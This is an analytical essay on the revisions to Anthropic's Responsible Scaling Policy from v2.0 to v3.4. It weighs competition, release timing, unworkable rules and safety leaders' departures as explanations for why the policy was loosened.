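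The appendix does not cover a model that helps novices make biological weapons but does not speed up AI research. For such a model, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it did not keep this promise.

The appendix began to matter in practice when Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

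### Risk Reports, the roadmap and external review

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain the threats it considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also say whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry.

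Version 3.0 fills a gap by covering internal models, since a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model falls within the rule. The rule automatically covers any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A Risk Report can also justify going ahead on the grounds that competitors already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto it did not have under v2.2. The report must also describe the competitors' safeguards and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still decide without approval from the board or the Trust.

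The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. The first roadmap's goals included launching unusual research projects on security and developing a method of attacking Anthropic's own models that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. By 2 April Anthropic had met two goals, launching the security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these goals is better evidence that work had begun than that risks had fallen.

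External review may be the strongest addition, but v3.0 requires Anthropic to commission one only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost everything and can publish their criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

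The reviews may come late, however. The chief executive and the officer approve a report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier but hasn't promised to.

Karnofsky defends the high bar for a compulsory review by arguing that nobody has much experience with such reviews and that an unreasonable reviewer could do serious damage. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. He concedes that the bar should ideally be lower, and says it is high partly because the drafters ran out of time. A voluntary review of the first Risk Report was already under way.

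### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic argued that three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. Its tests could no longer show that biological risks were low, but could not show that they were high either. Governments were prioritizing competitiveness over safety. And the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have chosen an easy-to-meet definition of ASL-4, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

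The evidence for the third problem is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible", but according to GovAI, the ASL-4 security that Anthropic dropped corresponds to Level 4. RAND's judgement about Level 5 doesn't show that Level 4 was unachievable.

Karnofsky makes a better argument, based on timing. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He thought other companies would treat such a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist because it could not prove the danger.

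Karnofsky also says that under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led anyone to make an unreasonable decision, though as a participant he is not well placed to judge. If he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can make a company less honest about its models.

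Karnofsky wants to keep some pressure on the company. He credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak on weapons topics, because staff across many departments knew the company had publicly set this goal. He expects a roadmap with ambitious but achievable goals to have a similar effect. Some colleagues doubted it would work as well without the threat of a delay, and he calls this an open question.

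Karnofsky's account also makes somewhat more plausible Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in v2.2 because it could not meet the old one, although Karnofsky does not say so. Some staff believed that the original goal included stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

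### What critics objected to

GovAI's analysts at first disliked the rewrite, but came to see it more favourably. They worried that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

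Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old rules, but he objects that people had relied on those rules. Some had supported Anthropic or gone to work there because they believed it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. He argues that Anthropic should lose trust for withdrawing the promise, even if withdrawing it was right.

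There is good evidence that staff presented the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the 2025 critique of Anthropic's cloud security, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports v3.0, agreed that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression.

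Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how one reads its right to amend the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that the old text had made the conditions for a pause clear but had not guaranteed that the text would never change. A critic replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Hubinger's distinction is correct, but a reader in 2023 would hardly have expected Anthropic to remove the central rule before it ever had to pause.

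Mowshowitz also objects that v3.0 lets Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else. Under v2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only in response to a less careful competitor. He is right that Anthropic can now cross first in a close race, though not when it has the clear lead that Appendix A describes.

Chris Painter of METR had a different concern, which TIME reported and Mowshowitz relays. Without a fixed threshold that stops development, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm. The new reports could reveal such a trend, but that would help only if somebody acted on them.

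### The amendments from v3.1 to v3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months.

| Version | Provision | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3.1 | AI research threshold | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | AI replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace expected without it | Unclear |
| v3.1 | Critics of Risk Reports | Separate internal reviewers | Internal feedback | Loosening |
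| v3.1 | Pauses outside Appendix A | Not mentioned | Anthropic would "strongly consider" them | Neither |
| v3.2 | Choice of outside reviewers | Trust consulted | Trust must approve | Tightening |
| v3.2 | Trust's access | No power to request a review, no regular briefings | Both | Tightening |
| v3.3 | Novel weapons threshold | Significant help towards damage far beyond COVID-19 | Substitute for a leading specialist, damage at least comparable to COVID-19 | Unclear |
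| v3.3 | Analyses between Risk Reports | Model exceeds those in the last report | Model exceeds all those with a published analysis | Loosening |
| v3.4 | AI research threshold | Double the pace expected without AI | Also double the fastest past pace | Loosening |
| v3.4 | Unredacted reports | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees | Loosening |
| v3.4 | Period a report covers | Up to publication | Up to 30 days earlier | Loosening |
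| v3.4 | Redactions in public reports | No duty to mark them | Anthropic discloses each one | Tightening |
| v3.4 | Several outside reviewers | Not mentioned | Each may review a different part | Unclear |

Version 3.1 came 37 days after the rewrite. According to Anthropic, readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies capabilities. It also adds a second way to reach the threshold, which is for AI to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The second test widens the threshold, but the first now depends on an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

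The sentence about pausing creates no duty, since Anthropic was always free to pause. The change to internal review may matter more. Version 3.0 called for separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in a Risk Report. The later wording calls only for comprehensive internal feedback, so the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the people who wrote the report. The v3.1 changelog mentions that Anthropic revised its use of internal feedback, but the summary on Anthropic's website does not.

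**Version 3.2** is the only one of the four that purely tightened the policy. The Trust can now ask for an external review of any Risk Report, so a review no longer depends on whether the models are highly capable or the public version is heavily redacted. The Trust can also reject a reviewer Anthropic proposes. However, the review may be private, which would do little for outsiders.

Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model that can "significantly help" no longer meets it; the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists through the whole design and deployment of a weapon. But the weapon no longer has to be far more destructive than COVID-19. Whether the new threshold is harder to reach overall depends on which condition a model would meet last.

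Version 3.4 narrowed the AI research threshold. Suppose AI capabilities once advanced at 10 points a year without AI's help, but would now advance at only 6. If AI raises the pace to 12, it has doubled the current unaided pace, which was enough to meet the threshold under v3.1. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest past rate, so it would have to reach 20. Anthropic said it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady overall pace gives little reason to expect.

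That reason is sensible, but the threshold also determines which models count as highly capable. By raising it, Anthropic postponed the commitments in Appendix A and the compulsory external review. The delay was short, since the company reported four months later that it had met the threshold.

The new rule on unredacted reports weakens staff oversight. Under v3.0, everyone with regular clearance could compare the full report with the public one and complain if Anthropic had hidden something important. Now at least 200 employees can, while the others see a minimally redacted version. Anthropic argued that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say in the policy how it chooses the 200. Ordinary staff can still see more than the summaries they received under v2.2.

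Anthropic used the full 30 days of the new allowance at the first opportunity, publishing its second Risk Report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July. It had introduced the allowance to avoid rushed analysis of recent changes, and had given a similar reason for lengthening testing intervals in 2024.

Anthropic also loosened the reporting rule for internal models. Version 3.0 required reports to cover an internal model if it posed significantly greater risks than the public ones under any of the policy's thresholds. Version 3.4 requires this only if the greater risks come from misalignment or automated research. An internal model that posed a greater biological weapons risk would not have to be covered on that ground until Anthropic released it.

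### The resignations and the drafting of v3.0

Sharma headed safeguards research, so his resignation counts as the exit of a safety leader. He resigned before v3.0 loosened duties in his field. Anthropic had expected to give its most dangerous future models ASL-4 protection against misuse by expert teams, but it now only recommends such protection. On these facts alone, the case fits the indirect form of the departure explanation.

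The drafting history counts against a link between Sharma's resignation and the rewrite. Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says early discussions of something like v3.0 took place in January 2025 and were widely accessible to staff. Karnofsky joined full-time that month to work mainly on the policy, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and began pushing for the change in February 2025. Thomas adds that even more staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Sharma left roughly a year after the work began and well after those drafts had circulated.

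Both accounts come from Anthropic employees who favour the new policy. But Karnofsky had little reason to invent an early start, since claiming one exposed him to the criticism that Anthropic had kept presenting the old rules as its policy while planning to replace them. The rewrite is also too extensive to have plausibly been drafted in two weeks.

Sharma's exit could still have affected the board's vote. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the vote may have come after Sharma left. Had he stayed, he might have urged the directors to reject the text or keep a particular duty. This supports the departure explanation only if he opposed v3.0 and had enough influence to change it. It is unclear whether he opposed it, or whether the policy played any part in his decision to leave. If he resigned because of the drafts, the loosening was already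 planned before he left.

An earlier departure could explain why Anthropic began the rewrite only if it happened before January 2025, which rules out John Schulman's in February 2025. Karnofsky's arrival fits the timing much better. He led the rewrite, and in 2023 he had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, the approach the rewrite replaced.

Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, also defended the change. He told TIME that it would not help anyone to stop training models if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy doesn't name the officer, so readers couldn't tell from it if someone else had since taken over the role.

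Sharma's absence could have affected v3.1 to v3.4 more easily, because he left before any of them took effect. The v3.3 weapons threshold is closest to his work, but it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Anthropic loosened the policy most clearly in v3.4, on AI research and access to reports, about five months after he left. Between his departure and v3.4, it also gave the Trust more power over outside reviews.

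Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, about two months after v3.4, so his resignation can't explain any of these versions. Joe Benton spoke out the same month. If either man headed a team, his exit could be relevant to the revision Anthropic was considering in November. But that proposal aimed to keep humans in control of AI development, which would probably mean tightening the policy.

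## Which other causes fit the timing and content of the revisions?

Competition fits the February 2026 rewrite best. Recorded failures to meet the rules explain several changes in October 2024, and an approaching release may well have prompted the revision of May 2025. All of these causes could apply even if no safety leader had left, but none explains every version. Version 3.2, for example, only gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power, which neither a launch date nor a competitor would have pushed Anthropic to do.

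### How soon did a new model follow?

If an approaching release caused a revision, the revision should come shortly before a new model and loosen a rule that the model would otherwise have triggered. The table shows the number of days from each revision to the next major model release, meaning a new Opus, Mythos or Fable model or, in 2024, the leading Sonnet.

| Version | Took effect | Next major model | Released | Days |
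|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited access) | 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited access) | 7 April 2026 | 5 |
| v3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 29 |
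| v3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | 2 and 14 |
| v3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 16 |

Five of the eight revisions came 16 days or less before a release. This could be partly chance, because by 2026 Anthropic was releasing models so often that many dates fell shortly before one. In the 150 days from v3.0 to Opus 5, it released five major models, on 7 April, 16 April, 28 May, 9 June and 24 July. On 69 of those days, or 46%, the next release was at most 16 days away. Three of the four later amendments fell that close to a release. If Anthropic had picked their dates at random, three or more would have done so about a quarter of the time.

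The release of v2.2 eight days before Opus 4 is harder to attribute to chance. The previous major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out 87 days before Opus 4, so a date picked at random between the two launches would have about a 9% chance of falling in the last eight days. The content of v2.2 also fits a link to the Opus 4 launch, because its insider footnote narrowed a security standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time.

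Version 2.1 came earlier, but its content also fits the explanation that Anthropic revised the policy to remove obstacles to a new model. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model, and Opus 4 was the first model it protected at ASL-3. However, the same version added a weapons threshold, which is evidence against this explanation because a company trying to remove obstacles has no reason to add one.

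The seven-day gap between v2.0 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably less significant. Anthropic later found that ASL-2 was enough for the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the weapons threshold was hardly an obstacle in October 2024. It is less clear whether the upgraded Sonnet came near the old threshold for autonomous replication, which Anthropic turned into a checkpoint that month.

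### The weapons threshold before Claude Fable 5

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Opus 4.8 is an unlikely reason for the change, even though MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* dates it to two days later, because Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a more likely reason because it is the public version, with added safeguards, of Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable than any earlier Claude.

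Under the wording in version 3.1, significant help to experts was enough, but the weapon had to be far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 raised the first condition and lowered the second.

In the system card for Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that the model was close to the new threshold but below it. Anthropic also expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success". That is hard to distinguish from significant help, so Mythos 5 probably met the old condition on help. It is unclear whether the model met the old condition on damage, because Anthropic assessed it against the new wording.

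The strongest evidence of specialist-level ability came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

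The exercise had only six teams, and all of them had the model, so it shows that specialists added little to the model, not that the model can replace them. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps.

Crossing the threshold would have changed little about Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic's plan for models that cross it adds little to ASL-3, and the company was already adding filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research. Only vetted users could get Mythos 5's biological abilities.

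But Anthropic would also have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met its stricter recommendations to the industry on misuse and theft, and the answer would probably have been no. In the system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Since the company published this itself, a wish to hide it is a poor explanation for the new wording.

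The February rewrite probably mattered more for this model than v3.3 did. Under v2.2, staff would have had to show that Mythos 5 was far enough below the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected a model above that threshold to need ASL-4. That would have been hard to show for a model "near the border" of a similar threshold. The company removed the rule 105 days before releasing Fable 5. That is a long gap compared with others in the table, but the content of the change closely fits the model's situation.

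Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on its public version. So the new wording affected more than one launch.

### The research threshold before Claude Opus 5

Version 3.4 raised the threshold for automated AI research 16 days before Opus 5. The threshold now requires progress at twice the fastest past pace. In a smaller change, the trend must now seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could lead" to it. Anthropic did not change the other way to reach the threshold, which is for a model to replace the company's whole research staff.

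Opus 5 probably would not have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic found the model's research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, which the company had assessed in June under the earlier wording. Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's outside testing was consistent with that conclusion.

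This comparison has a weakness, because Anthropic had been using something like the v3.4 test before it wrote that test into the policy. Under the old wording, the test was whether progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. In June, Anthropic relied partly on whether the model's score on an index of AI capabilities departed sharply from the historical trend. The two tests give different results if AI is speeding up research while other sources of progress are running out, so a strict application of the old wording might have led to a different conclusion.

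According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in its share-sale filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately, which is another reason for caution.

If Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid reaching it, the attempt had failed by November. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, still placed that model below the threshold, though with uncertainty. A day later, the company declared the threshold met based on the models it expected to build. A company trying to avoid that declaration would hardly have relied on a forecast when it had just assessed its newest model as below the threshold.

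Releases may also prompt revisions for an innocent reason. Staff who have to apply a vague threshold to a real model soon find out what is wrong with the wording. Fixing it would produce the same short gaps between releases and revisions, and could make the policy either stricter or looser.

### Rules that failed and rules that had not yet applied

If Anthropic revised its commitments because they were unworkable, we would expect it to have tried to follow a rule and run into trouble before changing it. This happened in October 2024, but most of the later loosenings came before the rule had been tested.

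| Rule | Changed in | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | v2.0 | Anthropic finished one round three days late |
| Example tasks for autonomy | v2.0 | Staff replaced them without amending the policy |
| Sixfold safety buffer | v2.0 | Tests in one field were not designed to establish it |
| ASL-4 tests defined in advance | v2.1 | No disclosed failure; due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model |
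| Defence against most insiders | v2.2 | No disclosed failure; Anthropic first activated the standard eight days later |
| ASL-4 security | v3.0 | Anthropic had not declared any model to need it |
| Pause if safeguards are missing | v3.0 | Anthropic had not announced such a pause |
| Risk Reports current to the day of publication | v3.4 | Anthropic had published one report |

The top three rows are the best evidence for this cause. But a failure shows only that a rule needed some change, and Anthropic chose the looser option each time. The two rows from 2025 are ambiguous. Anthropic may already have been training Opus 4 when it dropped the promise about ASL-4, in which case the tests were due or overdue. If Greenblatt's suspicion about the insider rule is correct, that change was also a response to a failure, but one that Anthropic did not disclose.

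Anthropic justified revising the pause and ASL-4 security requirements by predicting that it might be unable to comply alone. Changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it, but it means nobody learns whether the company could have complied.

Anthropic reported that it had implemented ASL-3, the one demanding level it put into practice, on its own and at reasonable cost. This counts against the idea that fixed commitments fail in general. But Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before meeting it, so its success doesn't show that the stricter version was feasible.

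There is a stronger case that the thresholds themselves were unworkable. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biology, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company also published three definitions of its research threshold in 134 days, in v3.0, v3.1 and v3.4, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". One of those rewrites added a second way to reach the threshold, as one would expect if Anthropic was revising it partly because it was hard to define.

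This cause does not explain well why Anthropic dropped duties that were easy to perform. In v2.0, it stopped requiring compliance reports to the Trust, and in v3.0 it dropped the duty to tell the US government about a dangerous model. Both duties take little effort, so Anthropic could hardly have found them impossible, though it may have had other reasons for dropping them.

### How the exception for competitors grew

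If competition caused the revisions, we would expect Anthropic to have loosened the duties that put it at the greatest disadvantage to other companies, and kept or added less burdensome ones. We would also expect its promises to depend more on what other companies do. The policy's provisions on other developers did change in this second way.

The 2023 policy made an exception for an extreme emergency only if AI would help defend against the danger, and it required Anthropic to make its case publicly as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival, however careless, would not have qualified.

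The October 2024 footnote extended the exception to any leading developer that posed a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The danger no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first.

Version 3.0 went furthest, because under Appendix A Anthropic needs evidence about its competitors before it owes a delay at all.

Anthropic is not known to have used either of the earlier exceptions. In v3.4 it still said the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the footnote and waited. One likely reason it didn't is that the footnote helped only a company that was behind. If Anthropic expected to reach the next thresholds first, no competitor would have crossed them without safeguards, and the old duty to stop would have applied in full.

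Kaplan, who was appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, gave the clearest testimony for competition as a cause. In an article published the day v3.0 took effect, he told TIME that Anthropic didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) attributes the remark to him, while Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes it to an unnamed executive. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

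Kaplan helped decide on the policy, so his remark is better evidence of motive than an outsider's guess. But it is also a public justification, and saying that competitors would overtake Anthropic may be easier to defend than saying that Anthropic could not meet its own standard. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests and slow government action. Mowshowitz thinks press accounts blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but were not wrong.

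Competition explains the direction of the changes better than their dates, since Anthropic had rivals throughout the period. It fits v3.0, in which the company dropped its most burdensome promises and committed to reports and public goals that need not delay a model. It also fits v2.0, which removed the duty to be financially ready for a pause. In the changelog entries for v2.2, v3.3 and v3.4, Anthropic does not mention competitors. It had little competitive reason to tell the US government less, and none to give the Trust a veto over outside reviewers.

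Events in November 2026 complicate this explanation. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei calls the steps he announced voluntary and unilateral. He considers a race to the bottom "very real" but believes a company can counter it by example, because recruits and customers reward responsible behaviour. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

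Kaplan's remark and Amodei's announcement are compatible, because Kaplan was talking about commitments. A company can hold back a model this month and still refuse to promise that it will do so next year. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but a pause in releases allows development to continue. So competition may have left Anthropic unwilling to bind itself but still able to act alone.

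Since February, several leading companies had signed a White House accord on safety, and Anthropic had declared its research threshold met. As a result, Appendix A could have obliged Anthropic to delay if it had a clear lead.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

The causes overlap most in v3.0. If Karnofsky is right that time was the obstacle, ASL-4 security was unworkable only because competition set the schedule. If rivals had agreed to wait, it might have been expensive but workable. Competition also affects release dates, so if Anthropic relaxed a rule to meet a launch date, competition may have been an indirect cause.

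The drafting history would help most with v3.3 and v3.4. The approaching release is a good explanation for the new weapons threshold if staff proposed the change after seeing that Mythos 5 met the old wording, but a poor one if they proposed it before they had any results from the model. Assessing Mythos 5 against the old weapons threshold and Opus 5 against the old research threshold would show whether either change affected the outcome.

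An internal estimate of how much ASL-4 security would have cost and how long it would have taken would be the most useful document for explaining v3.0. An estimate of a few months would suggest that Anthropic revised the policy because of competition, while a finding that no method would have worked at any speed would suggest that it did so because the commitment was impossible to meet.

Anthropic's future behaviour could also help distinguish these causes. If regulation forced every leading developer to meet the same standard, competition would no longer be a reason to avoid firm promises. If competition was the cause, Anthropic should then be willing to restore the duty to stop. If it still refused, the difficulty of the safeguards or a wish to keep its options open would be a better explanation.

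## What do the revisions show about the departure explanation?

Anthropic's revisions are strong evidence against the claim that a company loosens its safety policy only after safety leaders have left, but weak evidence against the claim that departures make loosening more likely. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had loosened its policy in v2.0, v2.1 and v2.2, and no safety leader is known to have left before any of these revisions.

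Somebody who blames departures could mean five different things. The table lists them, with the evidence that would count against each.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Anthropic, to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: a company loosens its policy only if a safety leader has left | A loosening without an exit | Three revisions with loosenings, no known exit |
| Sufficiency: a company always loosens its policy after a safety leader leaves | An exit with no loosening after it | No known exit, so no test |
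| Raised chance: an exit makes loosening more likely | Loosening is as common without exits as after them | No known exit to compare with |
| Shared cause: the same pressure produces exits and loosening | Exits and loosening do not become more common under pressure | Loosening amid competition, no known exit |
| Reverse cause: plans to loosen the policy drive safety leaders out | Leaders leave before anyone plans the change, or stay despite it | Leaders stayed through three revisions |

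### Why loosening without exits refutes only necessity

If Anthropic loosens the policy without a safety leader leaving, that contradicts the claim that loosening requires a departure. Departures could still sometimes cause loosening or make it more likely.

Anthropic is a good case for testing whether departures are necessary for a company to loosen its safety policy, because it loosened its policy several times and we can check whether a safety leader left before each change. It is a poor case for testing whether departures are sufficient, because that requires looking at what a company did after its safety leaders left, and Anthropic's stayed.

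The claim that a safety leader's departure is sufficient for a loosening also needs a time limit. Seven of the eight revisions up to July 2026 loosened at least one duty, and the longest gap between versions was 392 days. Whichever day a leader left between v1.0 and v3.4, a loosening would have followed within 392 days, so a loosening that soon after a departure is not evidence for the claim.

Researchers in other fields have confused "only after" with "more likely after". The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats helped cause social revolutions such as those in France, Russia and China, and Barbara Geddes disputed this. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* argues that Geddes's evidence is compelling only if Skocpol meant that a threat is necessary or sufficient for a revolution. If Skocpol meant that a threat makes revolution more likely, Geddes's data support Skocpol.

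Sekhon also quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who ridiculed the argument that something can't have helped one country prosper because another prospered without it. It would be the same mistake to argue that departures can't have weakened another company's policy because Anthropic loosened its own without them.

The shared-cause claim could still be true, because a pressure can have one effect without the other. Competition might lead Anthropic to loosen its policy while its leaders stay for the mission, the money or both.

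A shared cause can also make exits look influential when they are not. Suppose a company is under heavy pressure half the time. Under heavy pressure, it loosens its policy in 80% of periods and loses a safety leader in 50%. Under light pressure, the figures are 20% and 10%. Exits have no effect on the policy in this example, but the company still loosens its policy in 70% of the periods with an exit and in only 41% of the others, because most exits happen when the pressure is heavy.

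It is hard to tell whether a departure led to a policy change or the change led to the departure, because staff work on a new policy for months before the public sees it. A safety leader who resigns over a draft leaves before the new version takes effect, and so does one whose resignation clears the way for the change. Publication dates can't distinguish these cases, though drafts and the leader's own reasons for resigning might.

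The three revisions count against an extreme version of this claim, that every planned loosening drives a leader out. But a leader may tolerate a longer testing interval and still resign over the loss of the promise to pause. Critics of v3.0 argued that people had made career decisions because of that promise. If so, dropping it should have driven some of them away. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of people who had made important plans around it.

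### How far should the three revisions change anyone's mind?

One way to test a claim is to compare how likely the three loosenings without known exits would be if it were true and if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the odds of the claim should change. The percentages in this section are illustrations, not estimates.

If exits are necessary for loosening, the three loosenings could appear without exits only through a counting error, such as missing an unreported resignation. Suppose the chance of that is 5%, and the chance of seeing the three cases if exits aren't necessary is 60%. The cases are then 12 times as likely if the claim is false, which shifts the odds 12 to 1 against it. Someone who started at even odds would now give the claim about an 8% chance, and someone who started at 4 to 1 in its favour would give it 25%.

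Anthropic did not name the heads of two relevant teams, so an exit could have been missed. But the 5% chance of miscounting is the chance that errors affect all three revisions. If the errors were independent, that would mean a 37% chance of missing an exit before any given revision. A single unreported exit could cover both v2.1 and v2.2, which came 44 days apart, so two errors might be enough, at about 22% each. If the overall chance of miscounting were 20%, the odds would shift by only 3 to 1.

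The direct form of the explanation concerns only the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a miscount is much less likely. If the chance of a miscount were 1%, the shift would be 60 to 1.

The result is very different for the claim that exits raise the chance of loosening. Suppose a revision has a 40% chance of loosening the policy without an exit and a 70% chance after one. If an exit comes before one revision in three, the overall rate of loosening is 50%, the same as if exits had no effect and every revision had a 50% chance.

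A loosening without an exit then has a 40% chance if exits matter and a 50% chance if they don't, a ratio of 0.8. For three such cases, the ratios multiply to 0.8³, or about 0.51. Someone who initially thought exits were twice as likely to matter as not would end up at roughly even odds. The three cases therefore weaken the departure explanation meaningfully but are far from refuting it.

Cases with exits would be more informative. On the same figures, each revision after an exit that loosened the policy would have a ratio of 70 to 50, or 1.4, so two of them would cancel out the three cases without exits from 2024 and 2025. A revision after an exit that loosened nothing would have a ratio of 30 to 50, or 0.6, and would count against the claim almost as much as those three cases together.

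Seven in eight of Anthropic's revisions loosened something, a rate well above any of these illustrative figures. When the rate is already that high, a departure can't make loosening much more likely. A better measure would weight each revision by how much it loosened the policy, since dropping the duty to pause matters far more than changing the period that a report covers, but readers would disagree about the weights.

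The result can also depend on whether one counts revisions or days. Of the three revisions that took effect within 90 days of Sharma's resignation in February 2026, two loosened the policy, compared with all five of the others. Counted by revision, loosening was therefore less common after an exit.

Comparing rates per day reverses the result. Two revisions in the 90 days after Sharma left included loosenings, or one every 45 days, compared with five in the other 933 days between v1.0 and v3.4, or about one every 187 days. Such revisions were therefore about four times as frequent after the resignation. Both comparisons depend on this one resignation, which came after staff had drafted most of v3.0, so neither is good evidence about the effect of exits.

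Sekhon cautions that such comparisons matter only if they help us infer what would have happened otherwise. For v3.0, the question is whether Anthropic would have kept more of the old policy if Sharma had stayed. Even a long list of revisions and exits would not show this unless the revisions that followed exits were otherwise similar to those that didn't.

### How often would an exit come first by chance?

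Suppose safety leaders leave a company at random, two a year on average, for reasons unrelated to its policy. In any 90 days, the expected number of exits is 2 × 90/365, or about 0.49. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.49), or about 39%. So more than a third of revisions would follow an exit within 90 days, even though exits had no influence on them.

At six exits a year, the expected number is about 1.48, and the chance of at least one recent exit before a revision rises to 77%. Such an exit is therefore weak evidence for the departure explanation at a company that loses many safety leaders, which is where people are most likely to notice one.

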